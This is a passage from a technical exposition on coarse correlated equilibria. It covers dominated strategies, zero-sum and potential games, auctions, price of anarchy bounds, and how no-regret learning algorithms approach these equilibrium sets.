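> maximize δ subject to: the sum over d of σ(d) · u₁(d, c) ≥ u₁(r′, c) + δ for every column c,

where the σ(d) are nonnegative and sum to 1. The strategy is strictly dominated if and only if the largest δ is positive. This δ is also the loss to use in the bound. For R in Echenique and Friedenberg's game it is 1, which the fair coin toss between L and C achieves.

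*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* gives Conitzer and Sandholm's version of this test. It drops the requirement that the weights sum to 1 and finds the smallest total weight for which the weighted payoffs add up to at least the payoff of r′ against every column. If that total is below 1, r′ is dominated. This version requires positive payoffs, so we may first have to add a constant to all of them. Otherwise a strategy whose payoff is always −1 would appear dominated even if it were the only strategy, since setting its weight to zero gives a payoff of 0.

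The second step uses the coarse constraints. If D is the set of the row player's strictly dominated strategies, we solve

> maximize the sum of p(r, c) over all r in D and all columns c

subject to the coarse constraints of every player, p(r, c) ≥ 0 and total probability 1. If the maximum is zero, no coarse correlated equilibrium of the game recommends a strictly dominated strategy to the row player. Otherwise, the solution is an equilibrium that does so as often as possible.

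In the Moulin–Vial game, the largest probability of bottom is 22/29, about 0.76. The program reaches it with these probabilities:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **middle** | 0 | 7/29 | 0 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 2/29 | 20/29 |

The row player earns 89/29 by obeying, the same as by always playing top. The column player earns 154/29, the same as by always playing right. No coarse correlated equilibrium gives bottom a higher probability than this one. To check this, we give each cell a score that is the sum of three terms: 1 if the row is bottom and 0 otherwise, 7/58 of the row player's gain from obeying instead of playing top, and 1/58 of the column player's gain from obeying instead of playing right. The score is at most 44/58 in every cell. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, both expected gains are at least zero, so the probability of bottom is at most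 the expected score, which is at most 44/58 = 22/29.

The program must include the constraints of both players even though it measures only one player's dominated strategies. With the row player's constraints alone, the maximum would be 27/35, about 0.77, but the column player would reject the resulting distribution and always play right.

We can answer related questions by changing the objective. To find the largest probability that at least one player uses a dominated strategy, we maximize the total probability of all cells in a dominated row or column. In the Moulin–Vial game this maximum is 1, and the distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each of (middle, middle) and (bottom, right) achieves it. To count iteratively dominated strategies too, we also include the cells removed by iterated elimination. We can also require a minimum total payoff and minimize the probability of dominated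 play. With a minimum total of 8 in the Moulin–Vial game, that probability is the 2/3 found above.

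## Measuring how many outcomes each set admits

How much coarse correlated equilibrium adds to correlated equilibrium depends on the game. In the Moulin–Vial game, correlated equilibrium allows a single outcome, while coarse correlated equilibrium allows an eight-dimensional set of distributions. In some other games the two sets are identical, and in others they differ but every distribution in them gives the same payoffs.

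### Two strategies per player

The correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium sets coincide when every player has two strategies, because each coarse constraint is then identical to a correlated one. A player with two strategies faces the same constraints under both concepts however many strategies the others have, so in a 2×3 game the constraints differ only for the player with three.

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *On the Value of Correlation*, divide the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium by the highest in any Nash equilibrium, for games without negative payoffs. They prove that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a 2×2 game. Since the sets coincide there, the same limit applies to coarse correlated equilibrium. The following game approaches the limit as ε shrinks:

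| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, ε | 0, 0 |
| **bottom** | 1 − ε, 1 − ε | ε, 1 |

A mediator who picks each of the three cells other than (top, right) with probability 1/3 gives the players a total expected payoff of 4/3. The two pure Nash equilibria, (top, left) and (bottom, right), each give a total of 1 + ε, and the mixed one gives a total of 1.

Ashlagi and colleagues show that the limit disappears with one more strategy or player, since the ratio can be arbitrarily large in 3×2 games and in three-player games with two strategies each. In those three-player games, the correlated and coarse sets are still identical, so both can include outcomes far from any Nash equilibrium.

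Knowing a game's Nash payoffs also puts no upper limit on what correlation can add. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2007), in *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games*, prove that the Nash payoff pairs of a two-player game always form a finite union of rectangles. For any such union and any polygon containing it, they construct a game with exactly those Nash payoffs and exactly that polygon of correlated equilibrium payoffs. To add a payoff pair (x, y), they give each player three new strategies:

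| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0, 0 | x + 1, y − 1 | x − 1, y + 1 |
| **2** | x − 1, y + 1 | 0, 0 | x + 1, y − 1 |
| **3** | x + 1, y − 1 | x − 1, y + 1 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks each of the six cells off the diagonal with probability 1/6, for an average payoff of (x, y). Under the incentive constraints, every correlated equilibrium that uses this block gives those six cells equal probability and the diagonal none. Independent players who use all three strategies reach the diagonal with positive probability, so the block adds a correlated equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium.

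### Two-player zero-sum games

As shown earlier, every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the players expected payoffs of v and −v, where v is the value of the game. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) gives a short proof that the marginals of any such equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

A player who commits to a fixed strategy faces only the opponent's marginal distribution. The row player's coarse constraints therefore imply that no row earns more than v against p₂, and the column player's constraints imply that every column gives the row player at least v against p₁. If the players draw independently from p₁ and p₂, the row player gets exactly v and neither player can gain by deviating.

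The result also holds approximately. If no fixed deviation gains more than ε, the marginals form an approximate Nash equilibrium in which no deviation gains more than 2ε. One ε bounds the gain over the payoff from obeying, and the other bounds the difference between that payoff and what players earn by playing the marginals independently.

The joint distribution in a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash or even a correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, suppose the mediator picks one of the three ties with equal probability. Each player's expected payoff is 0 whether they obey or commit to any fixed strategy, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told "rock" knows that the opponent was told the same, and so would switch to paper. The game's only correlated equilibrium is for both players to mix uniformly and independently,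 whereas its coarse correlated equilibria form a three-dimensional set, all with uniform marginals and an average payoff of zero.

The theorem fails with three players, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who has only one strategy and receives the negative of the others' total payoff. Adding such a player to the Moulin–Vial game doesn't change the original players' constraints, so the device that picks each diagonal cell with probability 1/3 remains a coarse correlated equilibrium and still puts positive probability on dominated strategies.

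### Games that are strategically zero-sum

A two-player game is strategically zero-sum if we can make it zero-sum by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that depend only on the other player's choice. These changes don't change the sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, so the marginals of any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, as in a zero-sum game.

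The payoffs also match those of that Nash equilibrium. Each player's original payoff is a rescaled zero-sum payoff, whose average is fixed, plus an amount that depends only on the opponent's marginal. Correlation changes neither part, so if the game has only one Nash equilibrium, no coarse correlated equilibrium gives any player a higher payoff.

Moulin and Vial proved that these are exactly the games in which correlation cannot improve on a completely mixed Nash equilibrium, one where both players use all their strategies. In other games, correlation improves on such an equilibrium by slightly changing the cells' probabilities while keeping every row and column total fixed. The best fixed payoff B depends only on these totals, so it does not change. In a Nash equilibrium O = B, so any such change that raises both players' expected payoffs produces a coarse correlated equilibrium that both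 prefer.

By linear duality, such a change exists unless there are nonnegative weights λ₁ and λ₂, not both zero, with

> λ₁ · u₁(r, c) + λ₂ · u₂(r, c) = f(r) + g(c)

for some functions f and g. If both weights are positive, subtracting g(c) from the row player's rescaled payoff and f(r) from the column player's makes the game zero-sum. If one weight is zero, a player's own choice never affects that player's payoff, which is a degenerate case.

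In a 2×2 game, the only change that keeps each player's own action probabilities fixed is to move equal probability from both cells on one diagonal to both cells on the other. In the mixed equilibrium of Apt's Battle of the Sexes, the row player chooses F with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. Moving 1/9 from each cell where their choices differ to each cell where they match raises both expected payoffs to 1. In a zero-sum game, any gain for one player from such a change is a loss for the other.

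### Concave potentials: one correlated equilibrium, many coarse ones

A potential game has a single function P of everyone's choices such that, whenever one player switches, P changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Abraham Neyman proved in 1997 that if P is smooth and concave with a single maximum x\*, and each player chooses from an interval, then always playing x\* is the only correlated equilibrium. His result generalized Liu's 1996 result for Cournot oligopoly.

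The proof uses one deviation. A player told xᵢ can take a small step from xᵢ toward xᵢ\*. In a correlated equilibrium this step cannot pay for any player, and adding up the players' conditions gives

> E[∇P(x) · (x\* − x)] ≤ 0,

where ∇P is the vector of the slopes of P in each player's own choice. A concave function lies below its tangents, so the quantity in brackets is at least P(x\*) − P(x). The average of P(x) must therefore be at least P(x\*), which is possible only if the mediator always recommends x\*.

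The coarse constraints do not rule out this step, because its direction and size depend on the recommendation. Whether this freedom raises payoffs depends on costs, as a duopoly shows. Two firms can each make up to one unit at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 2 minus their total output Q. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 1/3 of a unit and earns 1/9.

Here coarse correlation cannot raise profits. Let m be the average total output. The firms' combined profit is the average of Q(1 − Q), which is at most m(1 − m). Their best fixed outputs would earn them at least (2 − m)²/8 in total. The coarse constraints therefore require 8m(1 − m) ≥ (2 − m)², or (3m − 2)² ≤ 0. So m must be 2/3, and Q cannot vary. The mediator may still tell one firm to make a little more than 1/3 and the other to make less by the same amount, choosing at random which firm makes more. Ray and Sen Gupta (2013),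 in *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear duopoly games*, likewise find that devices centered on the Nash equilibrium are coarse correlated equilibria, but small perturbations of them are not.

Suppose each firm's cost of making q units is q − q²/4, so that marginal cost falls with output. The potential is still strictly concave, and in the only correlated equilibrium each firm makes 0.4 and earns 0.12. A mediator can instead toss a fair coin to choose one firm to make 2/3 while the other makes nothing. Each firm then earns 1/6 on average, which is 39% more than in the Nash equilibrium and half of the highest joint profit the market allows. A firm that rejects the scheme in favor of a fixed output can earn at most 4/27, about 0.148, by making 4/9, so both firms accept. But a firm told to make nothing would make 2/9 if it could still choose.

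The earlier finding about duopolies and public good provision comes from *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2013). The paper covers symmetric two-player games with quadratic payoffs, where the best scheme uses only two strategy profiles.

The gain can also be tiny. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Coarse Correlated Equilibria in an Abatement Game*, study two countries that choose how much pollution to abate. Each benefits from the total but pays for its own share. In their main example, country 1's payoff is

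> (q₁ + q₂) − 2(q₁ + q₂)² − q₁².

In the Nash equilibrium, both countries abate 0.1 and get a payoff of 0.11. In the best coarse correlated equilibrium, a coin toss decides which country abates about 0.122 and which about 0.089, and each expects a payoff of about 0.1106. This is only 0.5% more, but the Nash equilibrium already achieves 99% of the highest possible total payoff, and the coin toss recovers just over half of the remaining 1%. By the paper's formula, the gain never exceeds about 0.6% in this family of games. When the cost parameter is at least as large as the benefit parameter, the Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

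The range of abatement is much wider than this small gain in payoffs suggests. In *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game*, Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2022) look for the coarse correlated equilibrium with the most abatement in the same example. In that equilibrium, a coin toss picks one country to do all the abating, about 0.306. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, this raises total abatement by 53% but lowers the countries' payoffs by about 35%. If the countries must do at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium, abatement can rise by at most 11.5%. Dokka and colleagues find that this improvement shrinks as the number of countries grows.

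### The spread in the Moulin–Vial game

Total payoffs in the Moulin–Vial game's coarse correlated equilibria range from 96/19 to 9, while its only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. Even schemes that never use top or left, the only strategies in the Nash equilibrium, can pay less than 3:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **middle** | 0 | 14/45 | 13/45 |
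| **bottom** | 0 | 4/45 | 14/45 |

By obeying, the row player earns (14 × 7 + 14 × 2)/45 = 2.8, and the column player earns the same. The column player chooses middle with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. Against this mixture, the row player's fixed strategies earn:

- top: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8
- middle: 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.8
- bottom: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The row player chooses middle with probability 0.6 and bottom with probability 0.4. The column player's fixed strategies earn:

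- left: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8
- middle: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- right: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 7 = 2.8

No fixed strategy earns more than 2.8, so all six coarse constraints hold.

No coarse correlated equilibrium that puts no probability on top or left has a total payoff below 5.6. Let s be the combined probability of (middle, middle) and (bottom, right), b the probability of (bottom, middle), and d the probability of (middle, right). Adding the row player's constraint against deviating to middle and the column player's constraint against deviating to right gives 2s ≥ 14b. Adding the constraints against deviating to top and to left gives 4s ≥ 2b + 8d. Since s + b + d = 1, these imply s ≥ 28/45. The total payoff is 9s, so it is at least 5.6. The lower total of 96/19, or 48/19 for each player, is possible only because the mediator also recommends (top, left).

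Every coarse correlated equilibrium pays each player at least their security level, the highest expected payoff that some strategy, possibly mixed, guarantees whatever the others do. Committing to that strategy is a fixed deviation, so the player's equilibrium payoff can't be lower. In the Moulin–Vial game, a row player who uses top with probability 3/4 and middle with probability 1/4 expects 2.5 against left, 2.5 against middle and 3 against right. No strategy guarantees more than 2.5, because a column player who uses left with probability 3/4 and middle with probability 1/4 holds the row player to that. In the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, each player gets 48/19, or about 2.53, which is barely above the guaranteed minimum.

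### Auctions and price competition

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) study first-price auctions where everyone knows what the item is worth to each bidder. They prove that every correlated equilibrium has the same outcome as a mixture of pure Nash equilibria. A bidder with the highest value always wins, and the seller gets at least the second-highest value.

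In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the seller may get as little as 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value, about 26%. In the worst case, two bidders both value the item at 1. The mediator draws a number x, tells both to bid it, and breaks the tie with a fair coin. The probability that x is at most y is

> F(y) = 1/(e(1 − y)) for y from 0 to 1 − 1/e.

A bidder who always bids y wins with probability F(y) and earns 1 − y when winning, for an expected payoff of 1/e at every y in this range. The average of x is 1 − 2/e, so bidders who follow the recommendations split the remaining 2/e equally and also earn 1/e each. Neither gains by refusing the scheme, and both earn more than in a Nash equilibrium, where each would earn nothing. A bidder who heard the recommendation before deciding would bid slightly above it and win every time.

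The same calculation gives figures for price competition. Suppose two sellers have no costs and a buyer will pay up to 1 for one unit from the cheaper seller. A seller who makes the sale at a price of 1 − x earns what a winning bidder earns by bidding x, so this game is the same as the auction. In Nash and correlated equilibrium the price is zero, but in a coarse correlated equilibrium it can average 2/e, about 74% of the most the buyer would pay.

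For n identical bidders, Feldman and colleagues prove that the lowest revenue is 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹ of the item's value, so competition soon narrows the range:

| Bidders or sellers | Lowest revenue, as a share of the item's value | Highest average price, as a share of the buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also give the item to a bidder who doesn't value it most. The winner's value may average as little as 1 − 1/e of the highest value, about 63%. In the example that reaches this limit, a player bids more than the item is worth to them, which is weakly dominated. If nobody overbids, the minimum rises to about 81%. Ruling out overbidding doesn't raise the minimum revenue, since nobody overbids in the 26% example. When one bidder values the item far more than everyone else, revenue approaches the second-highest value,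 but the item may still go to someone else often enough to cause a substantial loss of value.

### The price of anarchy and smoothness

The price of anarchy measures how much efficiency a game can lose in equilibrium. When players minimize costs, it is the highest total cost in any equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any strategy profile. Using a larger equilibrium set can raise this ratio but never lower it. For many games, a single proof bounds it for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

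The proof uses Tim Roughgarden's notion of a smooth game. Let cᵢ(s) be player i's cost in profile s and C(s) the total cost. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ < 1, if for every two profiles s and s\*,

> sum over i of cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s),

where s₋ᵢ stands for the choices in s of everyone except i. The left side adds up what each player would pay by switching alone from s to their part of s\*.

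Let s\* be the profile with the lowest total cost, and draw s from a coarse correlated equilibrium. Always playing sᵢ\* is a fixed deviation, so player i's expected cost is at most the expected value of cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ). Adding this up over the players and applying smoothness gives

> E[C(s)] ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · E[C(s)], and therefore E[C(s)] ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*).

The argument uses only fixed deviations, so the bound holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium, including those made up of dominated strategies.

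Congestion games are the standard application. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose that cost is ax + b for x users, with a and b nonnegative. If x players use a resource in s and y use it in s\*, a player who switches to it finds at most x + 1 users there. The proof then needs only the inequality

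> y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x²

for nonnegative integers. When y = 1, it reduces to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which holds because no integer lies between 1 and 2. When y = 0 it is immediate, and for larger y the right side is always greater. Multiplying by a, adding the b terms and summing over the resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The total cost is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2 times the optimum.

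The bound is tight. Suppose three players sit in a circle, each with two resources, g and h. Using a resource has a cost equal to its number of users. Each player can use either their own g and h, or the next player's h and both other players' g's. If all choose the first option, each has a cost of 2. If all choose the second, each has a cost of 1 for h and 2 for each g, a total of 5. A player who switched back alone would have a cost of 2 for h and 3 for g, also 5, so the second profile is a Nash equilibrium. Its total cost is 5/2 times the optimum.

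In July 2026, Georgios Piliouras and three colleagues at Google DeepMind objected, in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, that the ratio can change when incentives do not. Adding an amount to a player's cost that depends only on what the others do affects neither the equilibria nor many standard models of learning. But it changes the costs that the ratio compares. One of their examples is a 2×2 congestion game with these costs, where w is greater than 1:

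| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | w + 1, w + 1 | w, w |
| **B** | 1, 1 | w + 1, w + 1 |

Both (A, B) and (B, A) are Nash equilibria, and the first has w times the cost of the second. We can subtract w − 1 from the row player's cost whenever the column player chooses B, and from the column player's cost whenever the row player chooses A. This leaves every incentive unchanged, but each player's cost is now 1 in either pure equilibrium, so the ratio between the two equilibria's costs falls from w to 1.

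This game does not contradict the 5/2 bound, because its resource costs have a negative b, even though they are positive for any actual number of users. Piliouras and colleagues argue that such costs are realistic. If the first job on a machine takes one second and each later job takes two because it needs an extra second of setup, the cost of x jobs is 2x − 1. They prove that no finite bound holds once such costs are allowed.

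The objection matters most when payoffs are utilities, whose zero point is arbitrary. In the Moulin–Vial game, the worst coarse correlated equilibrium achieves 56% of the highest total payoff. If we add 10 to every payoff, it achieves 86%, although the players would behave as before. When costs are travel times or money, zero is meaningful, so the ratio is too. The 5/2 bound then limits a real loss, provided the costs have the form the bound requires.

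Even then, players can satisfy the bound while doing worse than they could guarantee alone. Consider a game in which two players each choose one of two machines, and each player's cost is the number of users on their machine. The optimum is to use different machines, for a total cost of 2. If both always choose the same machine, the total is 4, which is within the 5/2 bound, but each player has a cost of 2 and could guarantee an expected cost of 1.5 by tossing a coin. The coarse constraints limit each player's expected cost to 1.5, so no coarse correlated equilibrium of this game has an expected total cost above 3.

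## Judging what no-regret learning delivers

Players can approach a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium without a mediator by playing the same game many times and adapting to the results. Their learning rules only need to have low regret, meaning that no simple change to their past choices would have earned them much more. The type of regret determines which equilibrium set their play approaches. Where they end up in that set, and whether they stop playing dominated strategies, depends on the rules they use.

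### External and swap regret

Suppose two players have played T rounds, and in round t the row player chose rₜ and the column player chose cₜ. The row player's external regret is how much more the best fixed row would have earned:

> external regret = the largest value, over all rows d, of the sum over t of [u₁(d, cₜ) − u₁(rₜ, cₜ)].

Swap regret uses replacement rules instead of fixed rows. A rule ρ assigns each row r a row ρ(r) to play in its place. For example, one rule replaces bottom with top and leaves the other rows unchanged.

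> swap regret = the largest value, over all rules ρ, of the sum over t of [u₁(ρ(rₜ), cₜ) − u₁(rₜ, cₜ)].

One rule replaces every row with the same d, so swap regret is at least as large as external regret. Another changes nothing, so swap regret is never negative, although external regret can be. Some papers use internal regret, which considers replacing only one row with one other. For a player with m strategies, swap regret is at most m times internal regret, so if the average of one goes to zero over time, so does the average of the other.

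Both definitions hold the opponent's past choices fixed. They ignore how the opponent would have reacted to different play.

### From regret to the equilibrium sets

The record of play is the joint distribution that assigns each profile the fraction of rounds in which it occurred. Dividing the sums above by T turns them into averages over this distribution. Average external regret is therefore B − O, and average swap regret is S − O, where B, O and S are calculated from the record. If the players in the Moulin–Vial game cycle through the three diagonal cells, the record matches Moulin and Vial's device, so O = 4, B = 8/3 and S = 14/3 for each player. After 300 rounds, each player's total external regret is −400 and total swap regret is 200.

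If every player's average external regret is at most ε, the record satisfies every coarse constraint to within ε. As ε goes to zero, the record's distance from the set of coarse correlated equilibria also goes to zero. Otherwise, some sequence of records would converge to a limit while staying at least a fixed positive distance from the set. But that limit would satisfy every coarse constraint exactly, so it would belong to the set, a contradiction. The same argument shows that if every player's average swap regret goes to zero, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

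The record of play approaches the equilibrium set but need not approach any one point in it. Suppose the players in Apt's Battle of the Sexes both choose F for one round, then B for two, F for four, B for eight and so on. Every mixture of (F, F) and (B, B) is a correlated equilibrium, so neither player ever has positive regret of either kind. But the share of rounds spent at (F, F) keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3.

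Players who randomize independently in every round can still produce a correlated record of play if their mixed strategies change over time. The round number then serves as the mediator's signal. If each player settles on one mixed strategy, the record approaches a product distribution, and if regret vanishes, that product must be a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* that correlation without a mediator therefore requires play that keeps cycling.

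It also matters that the record is a joint distribution, because the players' average strategies don't preserve the correlation in it. Richard Gibson's *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* warns that a player's average strategy can be strictly dominated even when nobody has positive regret. Suppose each of two players gets 4 if both choose A or both choose B, 2.1 from choosing C whatever the other does, and 0 otherwise. If they alternate between (A, A) and (B, B), each earns 4 in every round and the record is a correlated equilibrium. But each player's average strategy is an even mixture of A and B, which C strictly dominates, just as D dominated the even mixture of U and M in Echenique and Friedenberg's game.

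The average strategies are safer to use in two-player games that are nearly zero-sum. Gibson proves that if the players' payoffs always add up to within δ of zero, the earlier limit of 2ε on the gain from deviating rises only to 2(ε + δ), where ε is the larger of the two average regrets.

### Learning rules that drop dominated strategies

A game's coarse correlated equilibrium set may contain dominated play that common learning rules never converge to. Regret matching, Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, gives each strategy with positive regret a probability proportional to that regret, and zero probability to the others. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study a wide class of rules that, like regret matching, play only strategies with positive regret whenever any exist.

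Suppose a player's largest average regret is ε, so that B = O + ε. A strategy with positive regret would have earned more than O = B − ε against the opponent's past play, so it is within ε of a best reply to the average of that play. As regret vanishes, the player's choices become almost exact best replies.

A strategy that always earns at least δ less than some other strategy earns at most B − δ against any average. Once ε is at most δ, the strategy's regret cannot be positive, and the player stops using it.

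Gibson's paper gives a bound for a player who uses regret matching with m strategies. If the regrets are based on mixed strategies, total regret after T rounds is at most √(mT) times the range of the payoffs, which is 7√(3T) in the Moulin–Vial game. Always playing top would have earned at least 1 more per round than always playing bottom, so the regret for bottom is at most 7√(3T) − T. This is zero or negative from T = 147 on, so the row player never uses bottom after round 147. The same holds for the column player and the middle column. When no strategy has positive regret, the player must pick one with the highest regret, which also rules out bottom and the middle column.

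For two-player games, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove a more general result. In the long run, the players' average choices behave like continuous fictitious play, in which each player keeps choosing best replies to the opponent's past average. Players using the learning rules they study therefore abandon strictly dominated strategies, and if iterated elimination leaves only one profile, play converges to it. The exponential weights algorithm, which gives every strategy some probability but strongly favors those that would have done well so far, has the same property.

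Gibson proves directly that, with any number of players, rules such as regret matching stop using each iteratively strictly dominated strategy after finitely many rounds, including strategies that only a mixture dominates. The proof does not rely on the general link to fictitious play, which remained unproved for three or more players.

Gibson applied this to computer poker. Programs based on regret minimization usually keep a running average of their strategies, because in two-player zero-sum games the average approaches a Nash equilibrium. With three players, the average has no such guarantee, but the current strategies provably avoid dominated play. Gibson therefore recommended using the current strategies, which also halves the memory the program needs.

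*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) extends the result to many more algorithms. A domination-avoiding algorithm rarely plays empirically dominated strategies, meaning those for which one particular alternative would have earned more in all but a small fraction of past rounds. If all players in a finite game use such algorithms, the share of rounds with iteratively dominated strategies goes to zero, provided the dominating strategies are pure. Each strictly dominated strategy soon becomes rare. For any strategy that was good only against it, some alternative would then earn more in nearly every round, so the players drop that strategy too.

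The class includes fictitious play, multiplicative weights (also called exponential weights) with a constant or decreasing learning rate, and every algorithm with vanishing swap regret. Vanishing external regret alone is not enough. Nisan and Zerah study two sellers who compete on price, where the cheaper one gets more customers but not all of them. In simulations, multiplicative weights and a second standard no-regret algorithm converged to the competitive price. But when customers must buy from one of the sellers, some other algorithms with vanishing external regret reach arbitrarily high prices, even though the Nash price is finite. The competitive outcome in the simulations was therefore due to the particular algorithms, not to their low external regret.

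Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, is not domination-avoiding. In an earlier study by Calvano and coauthors, Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. Such a seller can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a price war, so it may keep choosing a price that is dominated in the single-round game. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the single round is the right game to analyze.

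Conversely, a player can avoid dominated strategies and still have high regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example of ordinary fictitious play, in which each player best-responds each round to the opponent's past average. The two players get 1 and √2 respectively if both choose L, √2 and 1 if both choose R, and 0 otherwise. If their first choices differ, they always switch at the same time and never choose the same strategy. Each earns 0 in every round, while the best fixed strategy would have earned an average of at least 0.58.

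### Dominated strategies in every round

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras and colleagues, July 2026) proves that in some smooth games, the kind for which the efficiency bounds above hold, players can use algorithms with no external regret, approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at rate 1/T and still play strictly dominated strategies in every round.

Their example turns the earlier game with duplicates into a choice between two roads. A road costs each user 1 if one player takes it and 2 if both do. The dominated duplicate of each road is the same road with a pointless toll of ε, where ε is between 0 and 1/2. The players take different roads, swap every round and always pay the toll, so each has a cost of 1 + ε per round. Always using the same road would have cost a player 1.5 per round on average even without the toll, so every fixed deviation is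 strictly worse.

The algorithms that produce this play have two phases:

1. Each player stores a two-round schedule and a list of the costs that every strategy should have in each of those rounds. The player follows the schedule as long as the observed costs match the list.
2. If the costs ever differ from the list, the player switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm.

The players never leave the first phase when they face each other. Each still has vanishing regret against any other opponent, because the schedule is safe while the costs match, and the player switches to the standard algorithm when they don't. The algorithms are "uncoupled" because neither uses the other player's payoffs.

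This is a contrived way to learn. Someone who knows the game must choose the equilibrium in advance, write both schedules and start the players in step. The lists of expected costs already contain what each player would otherwise have to learn about the other. Piliouras and colleagues describe the algorithms as "adversarially selected". Their theorem is not evidence that ordinary learning rules behave this way, and a player using regret matching would eventually drop the toll.

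It does show that external regret alone cannot rule out any part of the coarse correlated equilibrium set, because the same construction works for any coarse correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities in any finite game. In the Moulin–Vial game, two such players could alternate between (middle, middle) and (bottom, right) forever and earn 4.5 each, whereas two players using regret matching would end up at (top, left) with 3 each.

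The problem shows up in swap regret from the first round. In the road game, each player would have saved ε in every round by taking the same road without the toll, so average swap regret never falls below ε.

### How many rounds learning takes

If payoffs lie in a range of length 1, the regret matching bound guarantees an average external regret of at most ε after m/ε² rounds. In the Moulin–Vial game, where the range is 7, it guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 14,700 rounds.

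Against an arbitrary opponent, no algorithm can make total regret grow more slowly than √T. When all players learn, however, their behavior is more predictable. Optimistic algorithms use this by treating the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich in which an optimistic form of multiplicative weights keeps every player's total regret nearly constant when all players use it. Average regret then falls almost as fast as 1/T.

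They also prove that two players who use optimistic mirror descent, a related algorithm, either come close to a Nash equilibrium at some point or soon produce a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, in which O exceeds B by a positive margin. In the second case, total external regret becomes more and more negative. Players with large negative regret may still use dominated strategies, because O can exceed B even in equilibria made up entirely of dominated strategies, as in the road game.

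Players can also reach low regret long before their current strategies are close to equilibrium. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) construct two-player potential games in which regret matching produces an ε-accurate coarse correlated equilibrium in about 1/ε² rounds, but its current strategies take a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to reach an ε-accurate Nash equilibrium. A good strategy may have built up very negative regret while it was unprofitable, and the players ignore it until that regret becomes positive. Regret matching⁺, a variant that resets negative regrets to zero every round, avoids the exponential delay.

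Past results cause a similar delay in iterated elimination. In the Moulin–Vial game, top earns at least 2 more than the middle row in every round after the column player stops using the middle column. But the column player may have used that column in all of the first 147 rounds, when the middle row earned 6 more than top each time, so top may first have to make up a deficit of up to 882. Under the regret matching bound, the row player can take until round 755 to abandon the middle row for good, about five times as long as it takes to abandon bottom.

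With more rounds of elimination, these delays can multiply. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, illustrate this with George Akerlof's market for used cars. Cars of high, medium and low quality are equally common and worth $1,000, $500 and $0 to buyers, who can't tell them apart. Sellers value them at $800, $400 and $0. Buyers learn not to pay more than the average value of $500, so owners of high-quality cars stop selling. The average value then falls to $250, and owners of medium-quality cars stop selling too, but traders can't learn this second step until the first has largely happened.

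Wu and colleagues assume that each player sees only a noisy measurement of the payoff from the strategy they played. They prove that a large family of standard no-regret algorithms, known as dual averaging, can then take exponentially many rounds to eliminate all iteratively dominated strategies. Algorithms with vanishing swap regret can be similarly slow. Their own algorithm, which gives old payoffs less and less weight, takes only polynomially many rounds. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) gives a faster method.

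The incentive constraints show why low swap regret doesn't prevent this delay. Suppose both players of the Moulin–Vial game have average swap regret of at most η. The row player loses at least 1 whenever they play bottom, so they play it in at most a fraction η of the rounds. The middle row is bad only when the column player avoids the middle column, and the constraints guarantee only that it is played in at most a fraction 5η/2 of the rounds. In a long chain of eliminations, these factors can multiply, so ruling out the last strategies may require an exponentially small η.

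### What low swap regret costs

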